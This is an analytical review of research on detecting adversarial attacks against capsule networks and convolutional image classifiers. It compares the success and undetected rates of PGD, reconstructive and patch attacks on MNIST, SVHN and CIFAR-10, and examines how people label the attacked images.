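For targeted PGD on Fashion-MNIST, CapsNet has a lower undetected rate than CNN+R almost entirely because fewer attacks on it succeed. The detector misses similar shares of the successful attacks, 18% for CapsNet and 19% for CNN+R. On SVHN, the detector itself works better with CapsNet. It misses about 55% of the successful targeted PGD attacks on CapsNet, compared with 86% for CNN+R and 91% for CNN+CR.

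Qin and colleagues report black-box results only for MNIST. Targeted PGD attacks computed on a substitute network succeeded in 1.5% of cases against CapsNet, 7.8% against CNN+CR and 7.4% against CNN+R. Untargeted attacks succeeded in 8.5%, 32.6% and 27.6% of cases, respectively. These results show that perturbations transfer less well between two capsule networks than between two convolutional ones. They don't show a difference between the detectors, because the undetected rate was again 0.0% for both kinds of attack on all three networks.

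A low undetected rate also does not mean that the classifier responded as a person would. Untargeted PGD changed CapsNet's answer on 99% of the MNIST digits. Unless people would have changed their answers too, CapsNet does not share people's sensitivity to these changes in the images, and the detector catches the failure only after CapsNet has answered.

### Digits with ordinary damage

Damage such as blur or fog is more likely to occur in practice than an attack, in which someone searches for the change that most affects one particular network. Qin and colleagues therefore also tested the detector on Corrupted MNIST, Norman Mu and Justin Gilmer's dataset of visually transformed digits. The transformations don't seem to affect how well people read the digits, but networks often misclassify the results. The table gives the error rate and then the undetected rate, which here is the share of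 all images that the network misclassifies and the detector does not flag.

| Corruption | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 10.3% / 4.1% | 6.7% / 4.2% | 8.9% / 6.4% |
| Rotation | 6.5% / 2.2% | 6.1% / 1.6% | 6.5% / 3.4% |
| Contrast | 92.0% / 0.0% | 72.0% / 32.6% | 73.4% / 49.4% |
| Inverted brightness | 91.0% / 0.0% | 78.1% / 0.0% | 88.1% / 0.0% |
| Fog | 83.7% / 0.0% | 66.0% / 0.5% | 65.6% / 0.1% |
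| Frost | 70.6% / 0.0% | 37.6% / 0.0% | 36.2% / 0.0% |
| Edges only | 21.5% / 0.0% | 34.6% / 0.0% | 23.4% / 0.0% |

CapsNet's undetected rate is at most 4.1% on each of the 17 corruptions. Its clearest advantage is on images with altered contrast, where it misclassifies 92.0% of the digits but the detector flags every error. CNN+CR makes fewer errors on these images, but 32.6% of all these images are undetected errors. CapsNet's behaviour is safer for someone who has to rely on the system. On most other corruptions, the three detectors perform about equally well.

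However, CapsNet has the highest error rate of the three networks on ten of the 17 corruptions and the lowest on three. Its average error is about 26%, compared with about 22% for each control. If people read the corrupted digits as easily as clean ones, every error is a case where the network disagrees with a person, and CapsNet makes more of them. The test supports the detector, as Qin and colleagues say, but it is also slight evidence that the capsule classifier relies less than the controls on the features people use.

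Some of these detections are also easy. All three networks flag every misclassified image with inverted brightness. Such an image has a white background, and a reconstruction network trained on light strokes against black cannot closely reproduce it, whatever class the network is given.

### An independent test with visible patches

Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, applied the same detector, with the same 5% false-alarm setting, to adversarial patches. These are visible, sticker-like areas that cause a network to misclassify almost any image they are placed on. They optimised each patch over many images, positions and rotations, then placed it over 40% of the test image because smaller patches rarely worked. They used matrix capsules with EM routing, and a convolutional network based on AlexNet with a class-conditional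 reconstruction like that of CNN+CR.

The figures below are for patches that target only the classifier.

| Dataset and network | Patched images flagged | Classifier fooled | Fooled and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 18.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| MNIST, capsule | 98.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| SVHN, convolutional | 24.9% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| SVHN, capsule | 83.5% | 14.7% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 30.9% | 30.7% | 23.5% |
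| CIFAR-10, capsule | 55.4% | 56.5% | 27.1% |

The capsule detector flags far more of the patched images on every dataset, which supports the finding that reconstructions from capsules are more sensitive to tampering. But the patches also fool the capsule classifier more often, which roughly cancels this advantage. The undetected rate, shown in the last column, is slightly higher for the capsule network on all three datasets. Deng and colleagues also built an improved capsule network, but its undetected rate was no lower than the convolutional network's on any dataset.

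This comparison is less controlled than Qin and colleagues'. The networks differed in size, and the convolutional network received enlarged images. The convolutional network was also much more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, at 80.8% against 68.0% for the original capsule design. Deng and colleagues stopped training the capsule networks after five days even if they were still improving. The test therefore can't show that convolutional networks resist patches better, but it does show that a capsule network can have a high detection rate without having a lower undetected rate than a convolutional network.

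### Pixel distance as a measure of resemblance

The detector assumes that two images look alike when, and only when, the Euclidean distance between them is small, but this is often false. If an image shows a white vertical line, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, on a black background, moving the line one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, for a distance of √40 ≈ 6.3. Erasing it changes 20 pixels, for a distance of √20 ≈ 4.5. The blank image therefore has the smaller distance from the original, though most people would say the shifted line looks more like the original.

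Such errors are less likely with centred digits on a plain background than with photographs. Qin and colleagues concede the problem, pointing to the CW attack on the SVHN dataset, where between 90% and 95% of attacks go undetected on every network. They explain that pixel distance is a less meaningful measure of visual similarity for larger colour images.

Qin and colleagues also revised their account of where the method stops working. Their first version, of July 2019, named CIFAR-10 as too complex for it, as Frosst and colleagues had in 2018. The 2020 version includes a capsule network for CIFAR-10 with a deeper reconstruction network, tested with attacks that target both the detector and the classifier, and places the limit at ImageNet and SUN, a collection of photographs of scenes. Backgrounds remain a difficulty. To reconstruct a photograph of a frog in grass, the capsule for "frog"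 would have to encode the grass, which has nothing to do with being a frog. Qin and colleagues write that reconstructing a whole ImageNet photograph from one class's encoding "seems misguided".

Qin and colleagues suggest replacing pixel distance with a better comparison, and their later work adds a detector that compares how the network classifies an image and its reconstruction. *MixDefense* (2021) proposes ContraNet, which trains a separate network to measure how similar the two are in meaning. *What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) develops the same idea of looking for a contradiction between an image and its predicted label.

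ContraNet meets the objection for detection, but it is much less relevant to the question of which features a classifier uses. Its generator receives the image itself and the predicted label, not the classifier's pose parameters. A bad reconstruction therefore shows that the label does not fit the image, but it is little evidence of what the classifier represented internally. Any other classifier that gave the same label would produce the same result.

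Some detectors also use reconstruction error to recognise AI-generated images. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that their accuracy falls to nearly random under attack, and questions relying on reconstruction error alone.

### What a reconstruction reveals about the classifier

A reconstruction shows what a decoder, such as CapsNet's reconstruction network, can recover from the pose parameters, but the classifier may not have used the same information. CapsNet's class score depends on the length of the winning vector, not its direction, so training can improve the reconstruction without changing what makes the vector long.

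In *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules*, Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2018) investigated what activates a capsule without using a decoder. They started from random pixels and changed them step by step to bring the length of one capsule's vector as close to 1 as possible. They repeated this from 60 starting points and averaged the five best images. If the capsule responds to the look of a pullover, the averaged image should resemble a pullover.

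In Peer and colleagues' own network, trained on Fashion-MNIST, this worked for most classes, but the image for the sneaker capsule showed nothing recognisable. Yet even early in training, the network classified 760 of 989 sneakers correctly. They concluded that the capsule was a "none-of-the-above" class, active for almost any input that did not fit elsewhere. But when they passed its vector to the reconstruction network, the output was a sneaker. The reconstruction network had been trained to produce sneakers whenever that capsule was the most active, whatever had activated it. Someone who looked only at the reconstructions would have wrongly concluded that the capsule had learned what a sneaker looks like.

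The example comes from a network with a different routing method and adversarial training, so it does not show that any capsule in Qin and colleagues' networks behaves this way. Peer and colleagues also tested a network with the 2017 routing, though with an extra layer of capsules. Images with only a few scattered bright pixels were enough to bring each of its ten output capsules to a length of 0.99. The network thus rated a pullover or a boot as almost certainly present where a person would have seen specks. This result is more relevant to the claim about human-like features because it shows a lack of shared invariance in a design close to CapsNet.

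The decoder objection probably doesn't undermine the detector, which uses the distance between the reconstruction and the input, regardless of whether the reconstruction looks sensible. In the sneaker example, the input was an unrecognisable pattern and the reconstruction was a shoe, so the distance should be large and the detector should flag the image. The same applies to the scattered pixels. But the objection does show that a clear reconstruction doesn't prove that the classifier relied on what the picture shows.

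The reply works less well for images that pass the test. A small distance between the input and its reconstruction shows that the winning capsule's vector contains enough information to redraw the input, and that the decoder can draw such an image for that class. The classifier could still have chosen the class because of a faint pattern that adds almost nothing to the distance. The reconstruction would not reveal that pattern, because leaving it out barely increases the pixel error that the decoder is trained to minimise.

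## Attacks that must also reconstruct well, and what they look like

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both it and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner had recommended testing detectors this way, and Qin and colleagues designed the reconstructive attack to do this. It searches for an image that the network misclassifies but still reconstructs closely.

The attack tests the detector and also helps measure which features a network uses. If a network recognises a 3 by the strokes that people see, an attacker should have to make a 5 look something like a 3 before the network classifies it as one. If the attacked image fools the network and passes the detector's reconstruction test but still looks like a 5, the network has responded to something that people do not see.

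### The two steps of the attack

The attack repeats two updates of the perturbation δ:

δ ← clip_ε(δ + c · β · sign(∇_δ J(x + δ, y)))

δ ← clip_ε(δ − c · (1 − β) · sign(∇_δ d(x + δ))).

J is the classification loss and c is the step size, here 0.01. The function clip_ε limits every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. The distance d is what the detector measures, computed for the class the network currently predicts. The first update raises the classification loss, as in PGD, and the second lowers the reconstruction error. The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the pixels. In a targeted attack, the first update makes the target class t more likely, and the second uses the reconstruction from the capsule for t.

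With β = 0.7, for example, the first update moves each pixel by 0.007 and the second by 0.003. A pixel moves by 0.01 in one round if both updates push it in the same direction, and by 0.004 in the direction that favours misclassification if they push it in opposite directions. The attack runs for hundreds of rounds, so a pixel can reach the bound in either case, and β mainly determines which update sets the pixel's direction when the two conflict.

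For targeted attacks, Qin and colleagues also tried a single update that follows the gradient of the weighted sum of both losses. The loss with the steeper weighted gradient at a pixel then determines which way that pixel changes. The two-step version was stronger, so they used it throughout. In a follow-up, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) tested a related attack on CIFAR-10 and found only a slight advantage for two steps.

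The second update can lower the distance by changing the pose parameters so that the reconstruction moves closer to the image, or by changing the image so that it moves closer to the reconstruction. If the target is "0" and the capsule for "0" draws a zero, the second update brightens pixels where the drawing has ink and darkens pixels where it has none. The attack therefore creates some resemblance to the target class, at least for CapsNet and CNN+CR. CNN+R has no class mask, so its reconstruction can still show the original digit.

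### Success and detection

R-PGD, the main form of the attack, uses PGD for the first update. The table gives the success rate and the undetected rate in per cent. The figure in brackets is the undetected rate divided by the success rate, which is the share of successful attacks that pass the detector.

| Dataset and aim | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted | 50.7 / 33.7 (66%) | 98.6 / 68.1 (69%) | 95.5 / 71.2 (75%) |
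| MNIST, untargeted | 88.1 / 37.9 (43%) | 99.4 / 87.7 (88%) | 95.1 / 70.5 (74%) |
| Fashion-MNIST, targeted | 53.7 / 29.8 (55%) | 78.1 / 72.0 (92%) | 94.6 / 88.4 (93%) |
| Fashion-MNIST, untargeted | 84.9 / 75.5 (89%) | 91.5 / 86.0 (94%) | 98.9 / 90.0 (91%) |
| SVHN, targeted | 82.0 / 79.2 (97%) | 99.0 / 97.9 (99%) | 99.5 / 99.3 (100%) |
| SVHN, untargeted | 98.9 / 97.5 (99%) | 99.9 / 99.5 (100%) | 100.0 / 99.9 (100%) |

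Qin and colleagues give conflicting figures for targeted attacks on CNN+CR with Fashion-MNIST, 89.8/84.4 in their main table and 78.1/72.0 in the appendix. The table above uses the appendix figures because the main-table figures are probably a copying error. They match the result for the untargeted R-BIM attack on the same network, while the targeted R-BIM result, 80.3/72.4, is close to the appendix figures. CapsNet has the lowest undetected rate with either version.

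This attack raises the undetected rate on MNIST, the share of attacks that fool the classifier and pass the detector, from 0% under ordinary PGD to between 34% and 88% across the three networks. CapsNet still has the lowest success rate and the lowest undetected rate in every row, but the detector hardly works on SVHN, where it misses 97% of the successful targeted attacks on CapsNet, compared with about 55% for ordinary PGD.

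CapsNet's lead has different causes on different datasets. In the targeted attacks on MNIST, the detector misses about two thirds of the successes on both CapsNet and CNN+CR. CapsNet's undetected rate is 33.7%, compared with 68.1% for CNN+CR. If the detector had missed the same share of successes on CapsNet as on CNN+CR, CapsNet's rate would have been 35.0%, so nearly all of its lead comes from attacks that failed to change its answer. For Fashion-MNIST, the same calculation gives CapsNet a rate of about 50% instead of 29.8%, so the detector contributes a good deal to the lead there. It also contributes in the untargeted attacks on MNIST, where it misses 43% of the successes on CapsNet and 88% of those on CNN+CR.

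These ratios are rough, because Qin and colleagues tuned β separately for each network and dataset to get the highest undetected rate. Giving reconstruction more weight usually means fewer misclassifications, so the success rate in the table depends partly on β. A different β might have fooled CapsNet more often but passed its detector less often. The undetected rate is the figure to compare across networks. Splitting it into resistance and detection only roughly indicates where the lead comes from.

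Qin and colleagues write that the attack is much less successful than a standard one at changing the network's answer. This is mainly true of CapsNet on MNIST, where the success rate of targeted attacks falls from 86% with PGD to 50.7% with R-PGD. In the other cases it falls by at most 11 points, and for targeted attacks on CNN+CR with MNIST it rises from 95% to 98.6%. The large drop could mean that an attacker cannot easily satisfy both aims on CapsNet without redrawing the digit. It could also mean that suitable images exist but the attack failed to find them, for example because routing makes the gradients misleading.

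The mask's contribution is less clear than Qin and colleagues suggest. They conclude that reconstructing from the predicted class alone makes the convolutional network more robust, and in the targeted attacks CNN+CR does have lower undetected rates than CNN+R. In the untargeted attacks on MNIST, its rate is 17 points higher. It also does worse against black-box attacks on MNIST:

| Black-box R-PGD on MNIST | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
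|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 4.2 / 1.0 | 18.3 / 11.0 | 11.3 / 4.8 |
| Untargeted | 10.4 / 2.4 | 42.7 / 24.9 | 25.2 / 8.9 |

The targeted attacks transfer about 1.5 to 3 times as often as ordinary PGD did, so an image that one network can reconstruct as the target class is also more likely to fool a second network. This would be expected if the second update adds real traces of the target class, though perturbations that people cannot see also transfer between networks.

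Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, repeated the untargeted attack and found a smaller lead for CapsNet. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack's success rate was 89.7% against CapsNet, 96.2% against CNN+CR and 100% against CNN+R. The undetected rates were 78.2%, 81.2% and 92.1%, respectively. CapsNet's undetected rate was 3 points below CNN+CR's, compared with 10.5 points in Qin and colleagues' experiment. When Gu and colleagues computed the attack on the capsules' votes, before routing, CapsNet's undetected rate rose to 86.1%, above CNN+CR's.

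Their MNIST figures differ more from those of Qin and colleagues. Ordinary PGD went undetected on CapsNet in 33.1% of cases, compared with 0% in the original experiment, and the reconstructive attack in 57.8%, compared with 37.9%. Both attacks succeeded less often than in the original, so the perturbations may have been smaller, which would also leave less noise for the detector to pick up. The undetected rates on MNIST seem to depend heavily on settings such as perturbation size.

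### The test on CIFAR-10

Qin and colleagues also ran R-PGD, with a bound of 8/255, on their CIFAR-10 capsule network, which classifies 92.2% of the clean test images correctly. They plotted the undetected rate against the false alarm rate instead of fixing the threshold at 5%. Black-box attacks went undetected much less often than white-box attacks, as on MNIST.

They then compared three ways of feeding the reconstruction network:

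| Variant | Input to the reconstruction network | Detection of R-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | all class capsules, with every capsule but the predicted one set to zero | best |
| DeepCaps | the predicted class's vector alone | slightly worse |
| CapsNet All | all class capsules, without a mask | worst |

A plausible explanation for CapsNet All's poor result is that its reconstruction network receives every capsule. If an attack changes the label of a frog image to "ship", the "frog" capsule may still hold a good description of the frog. The network can use that description to produce a close match, so the detector misses the attack. With the mask, the network has to reconstruct the image from the "ship" capsule alone.

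DeepCaps, a deeper capsule design by Jathushan Rajasegaran and others, is harder to interpret. Qin and colleagues write in their text that it passes on the class more explicitly, but in a plot caption they call its input class-independent. The caption fits the method better, because the input is a single vector with no position among masked capsules to identify the class, so any information about the class must be in the vector's values. DeepCaps may also have done worse because of other differences in its architecture.

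Qin and colleagues conclude that class-conditional information makes the network more robust. The comparison supports this for the detector, but it doesn't include a convolutional network, so it doesn't show that capsules have an advantage on photographs. They also don't show any attacked CIFAR-10 images, and their argument about human perception relies on images of clothes and house numbers.

### Which classes an attack can reach

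To explain why CapsNet did better, Qin and colleagues looked at how often the attack succeeded for each pair of classes. They ran targeted R-PGD on Fashion-MNIST with a bound of 25/255, about 0.1. Their evidence for shared errors is a grid with the original class on one axis and the target class on the other, where the size of the box in each cell shows the success rate for that pair.

For CapsNet, the boxes vary a great deal in size. Qin and colleagues noted in their first version, from July 2019, that most attacks on ankle boots failed. Those that worked had "sandal" or "sneaker" as the target. Attacks on shirts succeeded more often when the target was "T-shirt/top", "pullover", "dress" or "coat". The boxes for the two convolutional networks are much more even in size. Qin and colleagues conclude that visual similarity strongly affects the success of attacks on CapsNet but not on the other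 two networks.

They judged the similarity by eye and did not report a correlation between the success rates and any measure of it. The overall success rate allows a rough check. Fashion-MNIST has five classes of upper-body clothing and dresses (T-shirt/top, pullover, dress, coat and shirt), three of footwear (sandal, sneaker and ankle boot), and two others, trousers and bags. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of different classes, 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 26 lie within one of the first two groups. If every attack within a group had succeeded and every other attack had failed, the success rate would have been 26/90, or 29%.

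The actual rate for targeted R-PGD on CapsNet was 53.7%, at almost the same bound. So at least 46% of the successful attacks must have crossed between groups, and at least 35% of the attempts to cross must have succeeded. The groups could be drawn differently, but counting trousers as similar to dresses, for instance, adds only two pairs. The ankle boot and shirt examples are probably among the clearest in the grid, and CapsNet also accepted many changes between classes that do not look much alike.

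The contrast with the convolutional networks may be partly a ceiling effect, because success rates that average close to 100% cannot vary much from pair to pair. For rates between 0 and 1 with mean μ, the standard deviation is at most √(μ(1 − μ)). This limit is 0.50 at CapsNet's mean of 0.537, but only 0.23 at CNN+R's mean of 0.946. For CNN+CR it is 0.41 or 0.30, depending on which of the two published success rates is right. Even if visual similarity affected all three networks equally, an attack that succeeds almost everywhere on CNN+R would hide most of the effect. It would be fairer to weaken the attack on the convolutional networks until it succeeds about half the time, and then compare the grids.

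Other studies, using attacks restricted in some way, have found that success also varies across class pairs in convolutional networks, so this variation is not peculiar to capsules. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (2019) describes an attack that draws scratches on the image. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, getting a truck classified as a car, or a car as a truck, took relatively few attempts. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) reports that, when single-pixel attacks were used on one convolutional network, images of one class were easy to push into a second class but almost impossible to push into a third. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), many adversarial examples were classified into categories close in meaning to the original.

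Researchers can also measure the effect of similarity directly. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) uses language models and other sources to rank the possible targets for each class by similarity, then compares attacks aimed at the most and least similar targets. Qin and colleagues could have run such a test on their three networks, preferably with similarity ratings from people. Similarity of meaning only approximates similarity of appearance, and in the scratch study, distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, was not enough to explain the results.

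*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compares successful and failed attacks on 12 models that process both images and text. For all 12 models, the original and target images were slightly more similar to each other in the successful attacks than in the failed ones. The comparison grouped the attacks by outcome after they were run, so it does not show that choosing a more similar target would make an attack more likely to succeed.

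### House numbers that turn into zeros

The other observation is about sensitivities that the networks share with people. Qin and colleagues altered SVHN images to make each network classify them as "0", again with a bound of 25/255, and showed a random sample of the attacks that succeeded and went undetected. Many of the images that fooled CapsNet look like zeros. Qin and colleagues write that this rarely happens with a standard convolutional network, and they treat the contrast as support for their claim about human perception.

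If an attacked image really looks like a zero, CapsNet classifies it as a person would, and the detector is right not to flag it. The undetected rate then includes some correct behaviour as failure. This could completely change how to interpret CapsNet's 79.2% undetected rate on SVHN, depending on how many of the images people would read as zeros.

Qin and colleagues give no such number and write only of "many" images. In the first version, they acknowledge that some of the attacks on CapsNet are typically adversarial, meaning that they do not look like the target class. They judged the images themselves, knowing the target, and asked other people to label attacked images only in their follow-up study. The sample also has only one target class, zero, which is a plain ring, and the result might be different for a 4 or a 7.

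Their sample may slightly favour CapsNet because they drew it from attacks that had succeeded and gone undetected. If the overall rates also hold for the target "0", such attacks make up about 79% of all attacks on CapsNet but 98% of those on CNN+CR. If the attacks that failed on CapsNet were mostly on images that are hard to redraw, a higher proportion of the remaining ones would be convincing zeros.

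The bound matters more. Qin and colleagues call 25/255 standard in the caption to the first version, but in the follow-up they used 16/255 on SVHN and called that typical. A shift of 25/255, or 0.098, is visible. The attack can darken one pixel by that much and brighten its neighbour by the same amount, which creates or removes a contrast of almost a fifth of the full range. If the strokes of a faded house number differ from the wall by less than that, the attack can erase a stroke and paint a new one. It cannot do this to an MNIST digit with a bound of 0.1, because the strokes there are nearly white on black.

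Some images change class at a smaller bound. Gu and colleagues ran the reconstructive attack on a capsule network with "0" as the target and a bound of 12/255, and showed randomly selected SVHN images. They judged that some had turned into zeros and others had not. Large digits and digits with thin strokes were hard to change. This independently supports the observation at less than half the original bound. However, they gave no comparison with a convolutional network, so the result does not show that the effect is specific to capsules.

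The earliest images of this kind had practically no bound on how much each pixel could change. Frosst and colleagues made them in 2018 with R-BIM, using 100 steps of 0.01. For their iterative attacks, they set ε to the step size times the number of steps, which here gives ε = 100 × 0.01 = 1, so every pixel could move across the entire brightness range. An attack can then replace a digit completely, so it is not surprising that some results look like the target.

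The comparison between networks in that experiment is still informative, because the attacks on all three were equally free to change the image. On Fashion-MNIST with trousers as the target, only the images that fooled the capsule network looked like trousers. The attacks on the convolutional networks could also have produced images of trousers, but they reached the target class with images that did not look like trousers. No shoe in the capsule network's sample turned into trousers. For SVHN, however, Frosst and colleagues write that several of the attacked images look like zeros, and they do not limit this observation to the capsule network.

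Qin and colleagues explained the effect differently in their two versions. In 2019, they attributed it to the type of attack, contrasting standard attacks, which leave an image looking much the same, with attacks that take the reconstruction error into account. In 2020, they attributed it to the network, contrasting attacks on convolutional networks with attacks on CapsNets. Plain PGD against CapsNet would help to separate the two explanations, since it has no update that pulls the image towards a drawing of the target. The 2020 sample includes plain PGD against CNN+R but not against CapsNet.

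CNN+CR provides a partial answer, because the same attack also pulls its images towards a class-conditional reconstruction. If that pull were enough to turn house numbers into zeros, it should do so for CNN+CR too, but Qin and colleagues report that it rarely does. So something about the capsule network seems to matter, if their impression of the images is right.

The difference between attacks on CapsNet and CNN+CR need not come from the features that decide the class. Nearly all the attacks on CNN+CR pass the detector, so its reconstructions must be fairly close to the attacked images. If a 5 altered to be classified as a 0 still looks like a 5, CNN+CR's units for "0" must be able to reconstruct an image resembling a 5 closely enough to meet the threshold. CapsNet's "0" capsule may be able to reconstruct little except zeros, perhaps because squashing limits the length of its vector. An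 attacker would then have to make the image look like a zero to pass the detector, even if CapsNet's classifier had responded to a pattern that people cannot see.

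## How people label the attacked images

The researchers relied on their own view of the images when they reported that house numbers turned into zeros. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, a 2020 preprint by Qin and colleagues, instead used labels from people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It also introduced a new network, two new detectors and a new attack, so it tests a different system from the one in the earlier study.

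The new system aims to deflect attacks. If an attacker alters a 0 to make a network classify it as an 8, the system deflects the attack if the altered image also looks like an 8 to people, because the network's classification is then correct. Deflection differs from resisting the attack, where the network still classifies the image as a 0, and from detecting it, where a detector flags the image.

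### Background capsules and the cycle-consistency loss

In the original CapsNet, the capsule for one class had to encode the whole image, including any background. The new network adds background capsules, whose vectors go to the reconstruction network whichever class wins. Its last layer has 25 capsules, ten for the classes and 15 for the background. In the SVHN version, each vector has four entries, so the reconstruction network receives four values from the winning class and 60 from the background capsules. The mask sets the 36 values from the other nine classes to zero.

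This deals with the frog in the grass, but it also creates a weakness in the defence. The layer's design doesn't restrict the background capsules to encoding backgrounds. If they encode the strokes of a 5, the reconstruction network can draw a 5 even when the winning capsule is the one for "3", and the reconstruction will be close to the attacked image.

The cycle-consistency loss works against this. During training, the network reconstructs each image from the winning capsule and then classifies the reconstruction. The loss is

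ℓ_cyc = H(f(r(v)), f(x)),

where x is the image, f(x) the class the network assigns to it, r(v) the reconstruction and H the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving a low probability to the required class. It is small when the network puts the reconstruction in the same class as the image. Qin and colleagues multiplied it by 0.0005 and added it to the margin loss and the reconstruction loss.

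This loss uses the network itself to evaluate the reconstruction. A faint pattern that only the network responds to could produce a low loss, so a low loss does not guarantee that people would see the right digit in the reconstruction.

The new networks correctly classify 96.5% of clean SVHN images and 92.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Their error rate on SVHN is 3.5%, compared with 10.7% for the capsule network in the earlier study.

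### Three detectors

The system flags an image if any one of three detectors does:

- The global threshold detector is the earlier method. It flags an image that is too far from its reconstruction.
- The local best detector reconstructs the image from each of the ten class capsules in turn. It flags the image if some other class gives a closer reconstruction than the predicted class.
- The cycle-consistency detector classifies the reconstruction. It flags the image if the reconstruction and the image get different classes.

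Qin and colleagues illustrate the local best and cycle-consistency detectors with a picture of a 4. For the clean picture, the reconstruction from the "4" capsule has an error of 4, and those from the other nine capsules have errors between 7 and 61. After a PGD attack makes the network answer "3", all ten errors lie between 9 and 16. The local best detector flags the attacked image because the "4" capsule's error, 9, is lower than the "3" capsule's, 10. The cycle-consistency detector also flags it, because the network classifies the reconstruction from the "3" capsule as a "4".

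The cycle-consistency detector needs the matching loss. On a capsule network trained without that loss, it flagged 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so Qin and colleagues used only the other two detectors on that network. The full system detected more attacks, but it had both the loss and the third detector, so the comparison does not isolate what the loss contributes. No one labeled attacks on the network without the loss, so its effect on deflection is untested.

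### An attack on the classifier and the detectors

The new attack, CC-PGD, extends the reconstructive attack. The second step of each round also pushes the network to classify the reconstruction as the target class. The attack runs for 200 rounds, by which point its success rate has nearly levelled off.

The design of CC-PGD also includes a term that pushes the losing capsules' reconstructions away from the image to evade the local best detector. Qin and colleagues found that the attack worked best with this term's weight set to zero. They suggest that the term conflicts with the rest of the attack because all the reconstructions share the background capsules. The final version therefore targets two of the three detectors directly.

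The table gives the percentage of attacks that made the network classify the image as the target class, before any detection. The bound is 16/255 on SVHN and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | SVHN, white-box | SVHN, black-box | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 96.0 | 28.7 | 49.3 | 15.5 |
| CC-PGD | 69.0 | 37.0 | 46.8 | 12.9 |

On SVHN, CC-PGD succeeds less often than PGD against the network it was computed on, but it transfers to a second network more often, as the reconstructive attack did on MNIST. This again suggests that CC-PGD adds real traces of the target digit. On CIFAR-10, CC-PGD transfers slightly less often than PGD, so there is no similar evidence for photographs.

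With the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of clean images, 28.9% of defence-aware attacks (CC-PGD) on CIFAR-10 fooled the capsule network and went undetected. The rates for two earlier detectors were 97.8% and 98.4%. Much of that gap arises because the capsule network was harder to fool. CC-PGD fooled it 46.8% of the time, whereas attacks on the other systems nearly always fooled the classifier. The capsule network's undetected rate therefore could not have exceeded 46.8%, even without a detector. About 62% of the successful attacks on it also passed the detectors.

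### What the participants saw

Qin (2020), in *Detecting, Diagnosing, Deflecting and Designing Adversarial Attacks*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the study, lists the five sets of SVHN images that the participants saw:

- clean test images
- black-box attacks on the capsule network that succeeded and went undetected
- white-box attacks on the capsule network that succeeded and went undetected
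- successful black-box attacks on a convolutional network
- successful white-box attacks on the same convolutional network.

All attacks had a bound of 16/255. Participants saw one image at a time, drawn at random from the five sets, and chose a digit from 0 to 9. If an image contained several digits, they labelled the one closest to the centre. They had no time limit, and the researchers told them only that it was a research study. Five people labelled each of 1,500 images, giving 7,500 labels.

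Qin and colleagues then considered only the images on which all five labellers agreed. The labellers chose the target class for 69.7% of the black-box attacks on the capsule network and 14.3% of those on the convolutional network. White-box attacks on the capsule network resembled the target class less often than black-box attacks did.

Chance does not explain a gap of 55 points. Even if each set had contained only 100 images with unanimous labels, the margin of error would have been about 9 points on the first figure and 7 on the second. Qin concludes, as Tramèr and colleagues did earlier, that limiting the size of the change does not guarantee that an image keeps its class. The 14.3% also supports this conclusion, because it means that all five people chose the target digit for about one in seven of the unanimously labelled attacks on an ordinary convolutional network.

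The preprint first reports the 69.7% as a share of the unanimously labelled images, but its conclusion reports it as a share of all successful, undetected black-box attacks. The difference could be large. If the labellers had agreed on only half of those attacks, 69.7% of the agreed images would be about 35% of all the attacks.

Requiring unanimity excludes almost all images that people label by guessing at random. Participants had to name a digit even when they could not read one, and five people guessing at random would all pick the same digit about once in 10,000 images. But the requirement would also exclude an image halfway between a 5 and a 3, because the labellers would disagree, and partly changed images may well be more common in one set than in another. The full distribution of labels for each set would show how much this matters.

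*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalysed data from an earlier study, which had claimed that people can decipher adversarial images, and added new experiments. It found that people and convolutional networks agreed only weakly on such images, and that how much they agreed depended heavily on the experimental design. Qin and colleagues let participants choose from all ten digits, which is a fairly demanding test, but their choice of images is the weak point of the design.

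### The effect of the detectors on the sample

People labelled attacks on the capsule network only if the images had passed three detectors, while attacks on the convolutional network only had to fool the classifier. All three detectors are more likely to accept images that match what the network generates for the target class, so they should remove most of the attacks that still look like the original digit.

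This filter alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose 100 attacks on a network succeed and 14 of the resulting images look like the target digit, about the share in the convolutional set. If the detectors let those 14 through and flag 80 of the other 86, 20 images remain, and 70% of them look like the target. The classifier in this example responds to human-like features no more than the convolutional network does.

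A filter of that strength is realistic, at least for plain PGD. In the white-box setting on SVHN, PGD fooled the capsule network in 96.0% of cases, and fewer than 10% of all attacks went undetected. The detectors therefore flagged roughly nine out of ten successful attacks. CC-PGD images get past the detectors more often, so the filter was probably weaker on the mixed set that people labelled.

Every flagged image changed the classifier's answer. If most still looked like the original digit, as images altered by PGD usually do, then in the large majority of successful PGD attacks the classifier responded to something people do not see. Because participants saw none of the flagged images, the labelling study measures how far the classifier and its detectors together agree with people. Testing whether the classifier itself uses human-like features would require labels for all the successful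 attacks, flagged or not.

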